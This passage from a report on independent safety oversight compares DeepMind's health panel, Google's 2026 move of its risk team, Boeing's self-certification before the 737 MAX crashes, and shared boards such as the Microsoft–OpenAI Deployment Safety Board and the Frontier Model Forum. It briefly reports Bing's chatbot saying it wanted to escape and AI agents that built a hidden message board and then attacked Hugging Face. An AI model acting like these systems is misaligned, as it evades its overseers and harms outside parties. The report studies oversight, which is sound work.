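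| What it can decide | Recommendations only | Recommendations only |

The panel's members had asked for the pay, because unpaid work suited only people who could afford it or whose employers donated their time. DeepMind had asked for the notice period, which let it prepare a reply but not block publication. These changes tied the panel a little more closely to the company but had little to do with how the panel ended.

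### The end of the panel

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was handing DeepMind Health to Google. Five months earlier, the panel had asked whether DeepMind Health's promises could survive a decision by its owners. Digital Health (2018) reported that the move would help Streams spread more quickly across the NHS and that the team would stay in London under Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon. The panel would close. A spokesperson quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* said it had been "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global operation.

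That is a fair reason to redesign the panel, since a small group of part-time reviewers set up to examine work with the NHS could not easily oversee a worldwide business, but it does not justify closing the panel without naming a successor. In its last report, the panel had set out twelve principles for judging the company, on matters such as privacy, evidence and reasonable profit, and said they should apply worldwide. DeepMind had agreed to be judged by them. The panel seems to have disappeared because the unit it reviewed moved to a new owner that had never agreed to be reviewed. There is no sign that Google closed the panel to punish it for criticism.

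When DeepMind announced the transfer, it was unclear whether anyone would continue the panel's work. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, the remaining outside checks were the hospitals, whose contracts gave them control of the data, and the ICO, which expected the measures set out in its audits to stay in place. Both could hold Google to the law and its contracts, but neither was responsible for holding it to a higher standard than the law required, as the panel had tried to do with DeepMind.

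By the time of the ICO's 2017 ruling, Suleyman had assured the public that "DeepMind operates autonomously from Google" and that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Critics said the transfer broke this promise, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Google deepmind health app privacy concerns uk nhs medical data* (2018). DeepMind replied that the data remained under the hospitals' strict control despite the move.

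Each side was right about a different part of the promise. The health unit clearly lost its autonomy, but that does not mean anyone linked patient records to Google accounts, and the panel had found no evidence that anyone intended to. The public now had to take Google's word that the records were not linked, because the people who could have checked and spoken freely had gone.

### The risk team moves to global affairs

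Eight years later, in August 2026, Google reorganised DeepMind itself. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, became the division's senior vice-president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman.

Later that month, news emerged that DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, would move to Google's global affairs organisation in early September. The team assesses chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Global affairs handles public policy and government relations, including lobbying.

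DIGITIMES reported that staff feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access. According to Darth Sahara's Russian summary of the coverage, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), Google said the move would bring its safety teams together. It said the team would keep its access, computing power and headcount, and that Google would support publication of the team's work outside the company.

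These are the right promises, because testers need early versions of a model, enough computing power to run it through thousands of trials, and researchers who will explain odd results. But Suleyman's promise of autonomy also came from management, and it lasted only until management reorganised. In 2018 the panel advised giving such commitments some force that would survive a change of leadership, and that advice applies equally to the promises of 2026.

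### Closer to the builders or further away

OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, which raises the worry that staff will hesitate to challenge the person who decides their promotion. Google's testers no longer have that problem, because the launches they might object to belong to another department and their own managers have no model to ship. The three lines of defence framework includes a similar separation, so in this respect Google's new arrangement follows it more closely than OpenAI's does.

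Google's team may lose informal sources of information. Testers learn much of what they know outside formal requests, such as when a researcher mentions a strange result over lunch or a colleague tells them that a launch date has moved. Even if Google guarantees access to a model, the testers could still find out late that there is a new model to test.

The earlier example of finding problems and acting on them also applies to this trade-off, again with illustrative numbers. Suppose a team inside the research division finds 90% of serious problems and the company acts on 60% of those findings, so it deals with 54% of the problems. If the team finds only 70% after a move, the company has to act on about 77% of the findings to do as well as before. If distance from the builders gives the team enough authority that the company acts on 80%, the company deals with 56% of the problems, slightly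 more than before the move. If the company acts on only 70%, it deals with 49%, which is worse than before.

Global affairs also has its own interests, because its staff argue with governments about how strictly to regulate Google. A finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would be awkward in those arguments. The resulting pressure would probably affect what Google publishes more than how it tests. But the same office would have to explain to ministers and regulators why Google had released a dangerous model, so it also has a reason to want bad news early. Nobody outside Google can yet tell which motive is stronger.

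### Contracts that banned criticism for life

If the team's access or independence declined, its members would know first. In autumn 2026 it emerged that some DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had left earlier that month, also over military work, published the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for disclosures protected by whistleblowing law. He had formally raised this in September, but nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

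Current staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. Google responded in two steps:

- On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave.
- On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires.

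Google did not change existing contracts, and it still bars new hires from criticising the company while they work there. Staff want the clause deleted from current contracts too, because Google's promise not to enforce it gives them less legal certainty than an amended contract would. One employee told the Washington Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns about harms from AI, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

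British law limited the clause's force. Under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure qualifies only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A disclosure by a tester with evidence that a model was dangerous might well qualify, but this would be less certain if the tester merely thought that the tests had been rushed or that the new managers were uninterested. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the ban but still expected it to frighten colleagues into silence.

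Google said staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. These channels help when the leaders don't know about a problem, but much less when the complaint is about a decision those leaders made.

The dispute is limited evidence about safety review. Liguori and Kirsch objected to military contracts rather than to the testing of Gemini, and both spoke despite the clause. Kirsch's agreement dates from 2024, so the September move did not cause the ban. It is also not known how many of the 90 people in the responsibility team have signed such an agreement. The dispute does show that the company's own reviewers can have much less freedom than the health panel's members, who could publish whatever they found but saw the work only part-time.

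### Results since the move

By early November 2026 there was no public evidence that the move had caused the responsibility team to miss a danger, lose access to a model or have a report suppressed, or that it had improved the team's work. The lack of evidence of harm is only weak reassurance, because two months is a short time to judge and the contracts give some of the people who might know a reason to keep quiet.

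It is also not publicly known whether, before September, the team could delay a launch or only advise on one, and Google DeepMind's safety framework no longer names the councils that might review safety decisions. If the team could only advise, moving it did not remove a veto.

Google could easily settle part of the question by reporting whether it has kept its promise to preserve the team's headcount, computing power and access. It could publish the first two each year. For access, it could state how many days before each launch the team received the model and whether the team tested the version released to the public. None of this would reveal how Gemini works.

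## Boeing: safety engineers who came to report to company managers

Google's move is too recent to judge by its results, but aviation has a longer record. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to appoint the engineers who certified aircraft on its behalf. By 2009, large manufacturers appointed them instead. In 2018 and 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators later obtained Boeing's internal emails and test records, so we can trace what the company's reviewers knew and whom they told.

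### How a manufacturer certifies its own aircraft

An American aircraft needs several approvals before it carries passengers. A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety regulations, and a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can build that design reliably. An airworthiness certificate, issued for each finished aircraft, confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer must show that each part of the design complies with the rules, and someone acting for the FAA must examine the evidence and agree.

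For more than 50 years, the FAA has let some of the manufacturers' engineers do this second job, acting for the government while the company pays their salaries. Regulators in other countries have similar arrangements because insiders know the product and experts are scarce, the same reasons that supporters of merging usually give. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the blog View from the Wing, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 or more.

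The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work so that its own engineers could concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, is the fullest account of what Boeing's reviewers knew.

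### Who appointed the engineers

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each engineer individually. Some worked for a manufacturer and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. The FAA now authorised companies instead, and an experienced company could choose its own "authorised representatives". Boeing came to have about 1,500 of them, in a unit headed by a Boeing vice-president.

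| | Older system | ODA at Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer | The FAA | Boeing, with little FAA involvement |
| Who pays | The manufacturer, or a consultant's clients | Boeing |
| Who oversees the work day to day | A contact at the FAA | Boeing managers |
| How concerns reach the FAA | Directly | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |
| Who can withdraw the authority | The FAA | The FAA |

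The FAA wanted this buffer, partly because its experts were getting too many questions from Boeing's representatives. The representatives could still contact the FAA's Boeing office directly, but only with technical questions about an established way of showing compliance. An international team that reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA concluded that these layers prevented people from raising concerns freely.

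One engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that reviewers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. The old threat may have been weaker than the engineer implied, because the FAA seldom removed anyone. In one case it began to doubt an engineer's work in 1997 but let him keep his authority until 2001. Losing regular contact with someone at the FAA probably mattered more.

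The FAA knew before the crashes that some senior people in Boeing's unit were promoting the company's interests. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over problems ranging from badly shaped fasteners to falsified records at subcontractors. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in the unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing continued to appoint and manage the representatives.

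### What the reviewers knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it.

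In June 2013, Boeing staff worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function could lead the FAA to examine it more closely and require more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to "speed trim", an existing system. A representative whose job was to act for the FAA approved this. Boeing's lawyer later told the House committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but he left out the part of the record that limited the name to internal use.

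The FAA delegated more of the work as the project went on. In 2013 it had given Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA originally kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers but later delegated those too, even though it was meant to examine new and critical designs like this one itself. Boeing described MCAS as part of a familiar system, which may have made this easier.

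In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it more power over the aircraft. Three FAA offices needed to know:

- The office that oversaw Boeing had delegated the certification of MCAS. Boeing did not update the relevant plans or notify the office, which learned of the redesign only after the first crash.
- The office responsible for pilot training agreed, at about the same time, to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. It too learned of the redesign only after the first crash.
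- The office whose test pilots flew the MAX knew about the redesign, because it affected their tests. They did not tell the other two offices.

In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react faster. Several of Boeing's representatives knew about this test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

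In June 2016, after another test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Another representative asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Neither concern reached the FAA, and both problems later played a part in the crashes.

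The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018. The FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, while the MAX was still flying, and had not finished when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed that March.

### The survey on undue pressure

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 people took part. The committee's account of the survey does not give the number Boeing asked, but if the company asked all of its roughly 1,500 representatives, about a third replied. Among those who replied:

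- 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure.
- 80% of that group, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it more than once.
- 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, instead told Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be true. They suggest that many representatives knew how to report pressure but were afraid to, and more training in the procedure would not change that.

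The survey is good evidence that pressure was common among the people who answered, but weaker evidence about the effect of the change of system, because there is no matching survey of engineers appointed by the FAA. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both a company expert and an FAA representative. Boeing's engineers could have had all these problems under the older system. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

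### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act required the FAA to write a standard for safety management systems, the formal procedures a manufacturer uses to find hazards and make sure someone deals with them. The FAA had earlier set standards only for voluntary programmes. The FAA expected to finish the new rule in June 2024, more than three years after the law passed, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

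New procedures alone could not make the representatives independent. After the crashes, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not ensure their independence, as HSToday reported. The audit also found that FAA engineers were struggling to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing Boeing.

The law also ordered a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024, nearly five years after the second crash. They found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety, and procedures that changed so often that they confused employees, according to Koenig (2024). Some of the representatives they interviewed doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation, according to a summary by pslhub (2024). The same fear had appeared in the 2016 survey.

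The panel's report, which the FAA published, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

Meanwhile the FAA had taken back Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, first for the 737 MAX in 2019 because of the crashes, and then for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. View from the Wing reports that officials tried to return this right in August 2023 and that the inspector general later criticised the attempt, which had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787. The attempt stalled after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024.

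The next attempt was more careful. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and from September Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said that it and Boeing had produced "comparable production quality findings". On 20 July 2026 Boeing resumed issuing all the certificates, while the FAA continued to inspect and audit its production.

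Few comparisons of inside and outside reviewers are this direct, because both checked the same models from the same factories and only the reviewer changed from week to week. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, the findings should have shown it. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and badly wanted its powers back, so its staff had an unusually strong reason to be strict. The comparison also covered only the final check on finished aircraft, whereas MCAS was a design flaw that would have been present even in a MAX built exactly as Boeing intended.

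### How much the reporting line explains

The FAA's shortage of staff is one reason to be cautious about attributing the crashes to Boeing's control of the reviewers. The FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the work. Even if every representative had reported directly to this office, its engineers would have struggled to follow up on what they heard. But the shortage does not excuse the decision to delegate the MCAS documents, since even a small staff can review the most dangerous items itself.

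Other manufacturers also use the ODA system, and American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. If delegation to a company's own appointees were enough to cause a disaster, there would probably have been more disasters. But airliners crash so rarely that a weakened check could go unnoticed for years. Boeing may also have had more freedom than its peers. The international team that reviewed the MAX noted that the FAA let Boeing approve many of its own certification plans, which did not seem common at other companies, although the team had not studied them exhaustively.

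The FAA's own employees did not report to Boeing, yet they also complained of pressure. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service said that external pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited across the wider safety organisation replied, so the true share could be quite different. The House committee also found that senior FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that even after the crashes, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails. A representative who had taken a concern straight to the FAA might have found managers there who did not want to hear it.

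Managers can suppress information by stopping a reviewer from passing it on or making the reviewer afraid to do so. Information can also fail to reach the FAA because nobody is required to report it. The representatives had no specific duty to tell the FAA about the ten-second test, and they did not. Protection from retaliation helps against suppression, but it does little when nobody thinks they are required to speak. A rule requiring representatives to report any test with a catastrophic result would have covered this case, whoever appointed them. AI developers could adopt a similar rule for their safety staff and board committees without changing reporting lines.

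The table gives a rough judgement of whether the older system would have prevented each failure.

| What went wrong | Would the older system have helped? |
|---|---|
| A representative approved a misleading description of MCAS | Possibly, since the FAA would have appointed and overseen that engineer |
| Two representatives' concerns stayed inside Boeing | Probably, since each would have had a regular contact at the FAA |
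| Representatives did not pass on the ten-second test | Possibly, though they had no specific duty to report it |
| The FAA delegated the safety documents on MCAS | No, since the FAA chose what to delegate |
| Boeing did not tell the FAA's Boeing office about the redesign | Possibly, if an engineer had mentioned it |
| FAA test pilots did not tell other FAA offices about the redesign | No |

The changed reporting line best explains why the concerns about repeated activation and false sensor readings stayed within Boeing. These concerns came more than two years before the first crash, when Boeing could still have changed the design before any passengers flew on it. The House committee believes that FAA engineers who knew the details of MCAS would probably have noticed that it could overpower the other flight controls. That may be a little optimistic, since the FAA's test pilots knew about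 the redesign and did not raise concerns.

The rules would also have limited what better communication could achieve. In its draft review of MCAS, written between the two crashes, the FAA found that Boeing had complied with its regulations in both developing the software and disclosing information about it. A fully independent reviewer who checked only for compliance could have reached the same conclusion. So although the reporting line was one important cause of the failure, restoring the older system would not have been enough to make the MAX safe. The FAA also needed to keep the review of MCAS with its own engineers, share information among its offices and require Boeing to report dangerous test results.

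## Safety and review boards shared between technology companies

Boeing paid and promoted the engineers who approved its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. A shared council could avoid that conflict of interest if no single company controlled its members' careers. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release, and several large developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, where they exchange information about risks. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, was built for Meta alone, but its founders hoped other companies would use it too.

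| | Deployment Safety Board | Frontier Model Forum | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes it? | Microsoft and OpenAI | Member companies | Trustees appointed by Meta |
| Who pays it? | Microsoft and OpenAI | Member companies | A trust that Meta funds |
| Whom does it report to? | Microsoft and OpenAI | A board of members' representatives | The trustees, but not on its rulings |
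| What can it see? | Risk documents from both companies | What members choose to share | Case files, and Meta's answers to its questions |
| What can it decide? | Whether to approve a release, according to OpenAI | Nothing about a member's models | Whether a post stays up |
| What can it publish? | Unclear | Reports on good practice | Its rulings and advice |
| Who can abolish it? | Either company, by leaving | The members | Nobody at will, but Meta can stop adding money |

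The two companies have said little about how the Deployment Safety Board is run, so the first three answers for it are inferences based on the fact that it is a joint body.

### What the Deployment Safety Board could do

Microsoft has worked with OpenAI since 2019 and builds its models into products such as the Bing search engine. In a policy paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had established the processes of their joint safety board in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one would go to the board before its first release. Staff from both companies documented the risks they had found, how they had tested for them and what they had done about them. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own review of each product that used one of these models, since a product can have safeguards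 that the model alone lacks.

Microsoft called this a review process. OpenAI went further and said the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress, quoted that phrase in a letter to Altman and asked what the threshold was, how the board reached its decisions and who could veto a release. They had to ask this three years after the board's processes began, which suggests the companies had told the public little.

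### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to his account in a New York Times report, which the NZ Herald republished in June 2024, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

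Microsoft's explanation changed over time:

- In February 2023 it said that its chat tests in India had used earlier models, according to Semafor.
- In June 2024 its spokesperson Frank Shaw said that the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.
- By August 2024, according to Warren and Trahan, Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval.

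Kokotajlo's account was second-hand. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained in November 2022 about a chatbot called Sydney, the name Bing's chatbot later gave itself, but the complaint does not show which model Bing was using, since an older one could also have upset users. Microsoft's reported admission is better evidence, because the company had good reason to keep denying the story. NeuronFeed reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it.

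OpenAI's directors learned of the breach in India by chance. At a meeting in December 2022, Altman reportedly assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. As another director, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about the breach. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

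The article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that the dismissal had nothing to do with its safety practices, because the directors could have considered the test fairly harmless and still objected that nobody told them about it.

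The board's main weakness was that it depended on Microsoft, which ran Bing, to ask for permission. If a Bing team went ahead without asking, the board could complain afterwards, but half of the board's authority came from Microsoft. OpenAI also developed its models on Microsoft's computers and relied on Microsoft for billions of dollars of investment, so OpenAI's representatives had a strong reason not to force a confrontation.

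A simple technical rule that kept anyone outside the research teams from running a new model until the board had recorded its approval might have worked better. A product team could not then have skipped the review by mistake or out of impatience. This would have helped whether the board was shared or belonged to OpenAI alone, so the joint structure explains only part of the failure. The joint structure probably mattered more afterward, because a board that OpenAI fully controlled would have found it easier to complain publicly.

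The wider release also went badly. In February 2023 the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine. Microsoft then limited the number of replies in each conversation, which made such talk less likely. Microsoft's separate product review had a better opportunity than the joint board to catch this problem, because it examined Bing while the board examined the model.

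### What became of the board after 2025

In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced a non-binding agreement on the next phase of their partnership. In their short statement, they mentioned a "shared commitment to safety" but not the Deployment Safety Board. The final deal in October gave Microsoft a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's new public benefit corporation and rights to its technology until 2032. It also provided for an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because some commercial terms depended on whether it had. The companies did not mention the board in their public summary of the deal either.

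Neither company appears to have announced whether the shared board still meets. It may have continued unchanged, since a summary of a commercial deal need not list every safety procedure. But the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board now holds a clearer veto. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee's authority covers OpenAI "and its controlled affiliates".

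Microsoft is not one of those affiliates. The committee can presumably stop OpenAI from handing over a model, but it has no obvious authority over how Microsoft uses the model afterward. The joint board was supposed to cover this situation. If the board has lapsed, the only remaining check on a Microsoft product is Microsoft's own review.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a nonprofit industry body funded by its members, whose representatives sit on its board.

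The Forum's founding announcement, as published by Anthropic, lists four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting uses of AI such as early cancer detection. The first objective includes enabling "independent, standardized evaluations", so the founders wanted outside testing of models. But none of the objectives includes judging whether a member should release a model.

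In October 2023 the founders of the Frontier Model Forum appointed Chris Meserole, a specialist in AI governance, as its first executive director and announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The fund pays researchers outside the companies for useful work, such as developing better tests, but they have no authority to make a company run those tests.

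In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- flaws in models or their safeguards that someone could exploit
- threats, such as attempts to misuse a model or break into a developer's systems
- capabilities of concern, meaning new abilities that could help someone cause serious harm

Suppose Google finds a way of phrasing questions that gets its model to explain how to make a dangerous virus. The same trick may work on models from Anthropic or OpenAI, because developers train their models in similar ways. A quick warning would let those companies fix the flaw before anyone uses it. No reviewer inside a single company, however independent, could supply that warning.

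### Sharing information and reviewing decisions

The Forum gives companies information and leaves the decisions to them, while a review body judges whether a company has decided correctly. They are easy to confuse because both hold meetings about dangerous models. The difference matters when a company refuses to act, because members of an information-sharing body can then only try to persuade it.

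Sharing information might have helped before the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' improvised message board in May. If OpenAI had told the other Forum members then, an engineer elsewhere might have recognised the danger, and the other companies could have checked their own systems. But nobody at the Forum could have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests, and a warning might never have reached Hugging Face, which was not a member. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the other members anything before the attack.

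Companies can agree to share safety information more easily than they can agree to be reviewed. An accident at one developer could bring lawsuits and strict new laws for all of them, so each has some interest in helping its rivals avoid one. A company that reports a flaw still takes a risk, because competitors learn about a weakness in its product and the report could leak to the press. Members will therefore most readily share information that is urgent and not too embarrassing. A reviewer also needs the embarrassing information, such as evidence that managers ignored a warning.

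Cooperation can also create a shared blind spot. If all the members adopt the same test for biological risks and it misses one route to a weapon, they will all miss that route. The Forum could reduce this risk by encouraging members to test the same danger in different ways, though that would make their results harder to compare.

### Meta's Oversight Board: binding on posts, advisory on policy

Facebook, now Meta, set up its Oversight Board to hear appeals over content the company removes or leaves up. The board began taking cases in October 2020, and its members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members. Its trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they ruled on a case.

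Under the board's charter, its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta must also consider applying a ruling to identical posts. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations but can refuse to follow them.

By the end of 2021, the board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, fewer than one for every 50,000 appeals. It overturned Meta's decision in 14 of those cases, or 70%, which shows that people whose salaries come from Meta's money were willing to rule against the company. That rate doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong overall, because the board deliberately chooses difficult and important cases.

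By the board's own count in December 2025, Meta had acted on about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it had received. Meta had also consistently followed the board's binding rulings. The 75% is impressive for a body that can only advise on policy, but it gives a clearer notice to users whose posts Meta removes the same weight as a change that would make Meta lose millions of users.

The board depends on Meta for information. When it examined the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and only partly answered two. Later that year the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a system that gave prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed. The board had learned important facts about the system from documents leaked by a former employee.

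In January 2025 Meta made some of its largest policy changes in years without first asking the board for advice. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, replaced it with notes written by users, and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board wrote that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and called on it to assess their effects on human rights.

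Meta had not broken a binding ruling, because the charter let it change its policies at any time. The board could decide whether a particular post should stay up, but Meta wrote the rules that applied to millions of similar posts. The board could still publish its criticism and apply human rights standards in future cases, and Meta later asked for the board's advice on extending the user-written notes to other countries.

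The board has also worked on AI, but only where AI affects what people post. In February 2024 it called Meta's policy on manipulated videos incoherent, and Meta agreed to label far more AI-generated content. The board's charter gives it no power over whether Meta releases a new AI model. By the end of 2025, Meta was the only company bound by the board's rulings.

The board has come closest to serving other companies through the Appeals Centre Europe, a separate organisation started with a grant from the board's trust. It hears disputes about posts on several companies' platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The companies pay a fee for each case but do not have to accept the result.

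### Why competitors may hold back

A shared safety board would need people who understand advanced AI, and many of them work for the companies it would review. If member companies' representatives sat on the board, each would know that the same people would review its own company's next model. An OpenAI representative who voted to delay a Google model in March might face an annoyed Google representative when OpenAI's model came up for review in May. Both could become lenient without ever discussing a deal. A company could also exaggerate a risk to slow down a rival.

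When rivals agree to delay one another's products, competition regulators may suspect a cartel, even if the motive is safety. Companies also don't want competitors to see their unreleased models, but a reviewer who cannot see a model has little evidence for judging it. Sharing selected information about a flaw raises fewer of these problems, which may be why the Forum does that and leaves release decisions to its members.

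Microsoft and OpenAI could attempt a joint review because they were partners with a common interest in the same models. That changed as OpenAI sold more of its products directly to businesses, and Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. Partners may share secrets at first, but a review that relies on goodwill becomes weaker when they start competing for customers.

These problems can be overcome. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through an industry body, though unlike AI developers, they rarely compete for the same customers. A shared AI board could employ its own reviewers, as the Oversight Board does, and keep the companies' representatives out of individual decisions. The reviewers would need strict rules on confidentiality and on taking jobs with the companies they review.

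### Is a shared board harder to abolish?

Supporters of shared boards argue that if six companies funded a board, one chief executive could not close it. Boards tied to a single company have lacked that protection. DeepMind's health panel closed when Google took over the unit it reviewed, and Google shut its AI advisory council after a week.

This argument is good when there are many members. With only two, as on the Deployment Safety Board, either can end the arrangement by leaving. The Frontier Model Forum could survive the loss of one of its six founding and early members, but a board's survival matters less than its authority over releases. If a developer leaves a review board just before releasing a dangerous model, the board loses authority over that release when review is most needed.

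Of the three bodies, the Oversight Board would be the hardest for its sponsor to close quickly, although it was built for a single company. Its protection comes from money that Meta has already given away and from trustees who stand between Meta and the board's members. A shared AI board could have both protections, along with several years of funding paid in advance. Member companies could also agree by contract to give a year's notice before leaving and to submit any model they release during that year to the board. A company might still break the contract and accept the penalty, but it would have to do so openly.

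A law can make it even harder for companies to leave a shared review system. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms such as TikTok and YouTube to engage with certified dispute bodies, so they cannot avoid the European appeals system by resigning from it. But the Act does not make these bodies' decisions binding, so companies can reject them.

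## Industry-run safety bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

The shared bodies in technology are too new or too weak to show whether joint review makes an industry safer, but nuclear power and chemicals have longer records. American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care ten years later. Regulators and industry veterans give INPO much of the credit for the safety of American reactors. Economists who studied Responsible Care found that its members polluted no less than comparable companies, and possibly more.

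### How INPO inspects its members

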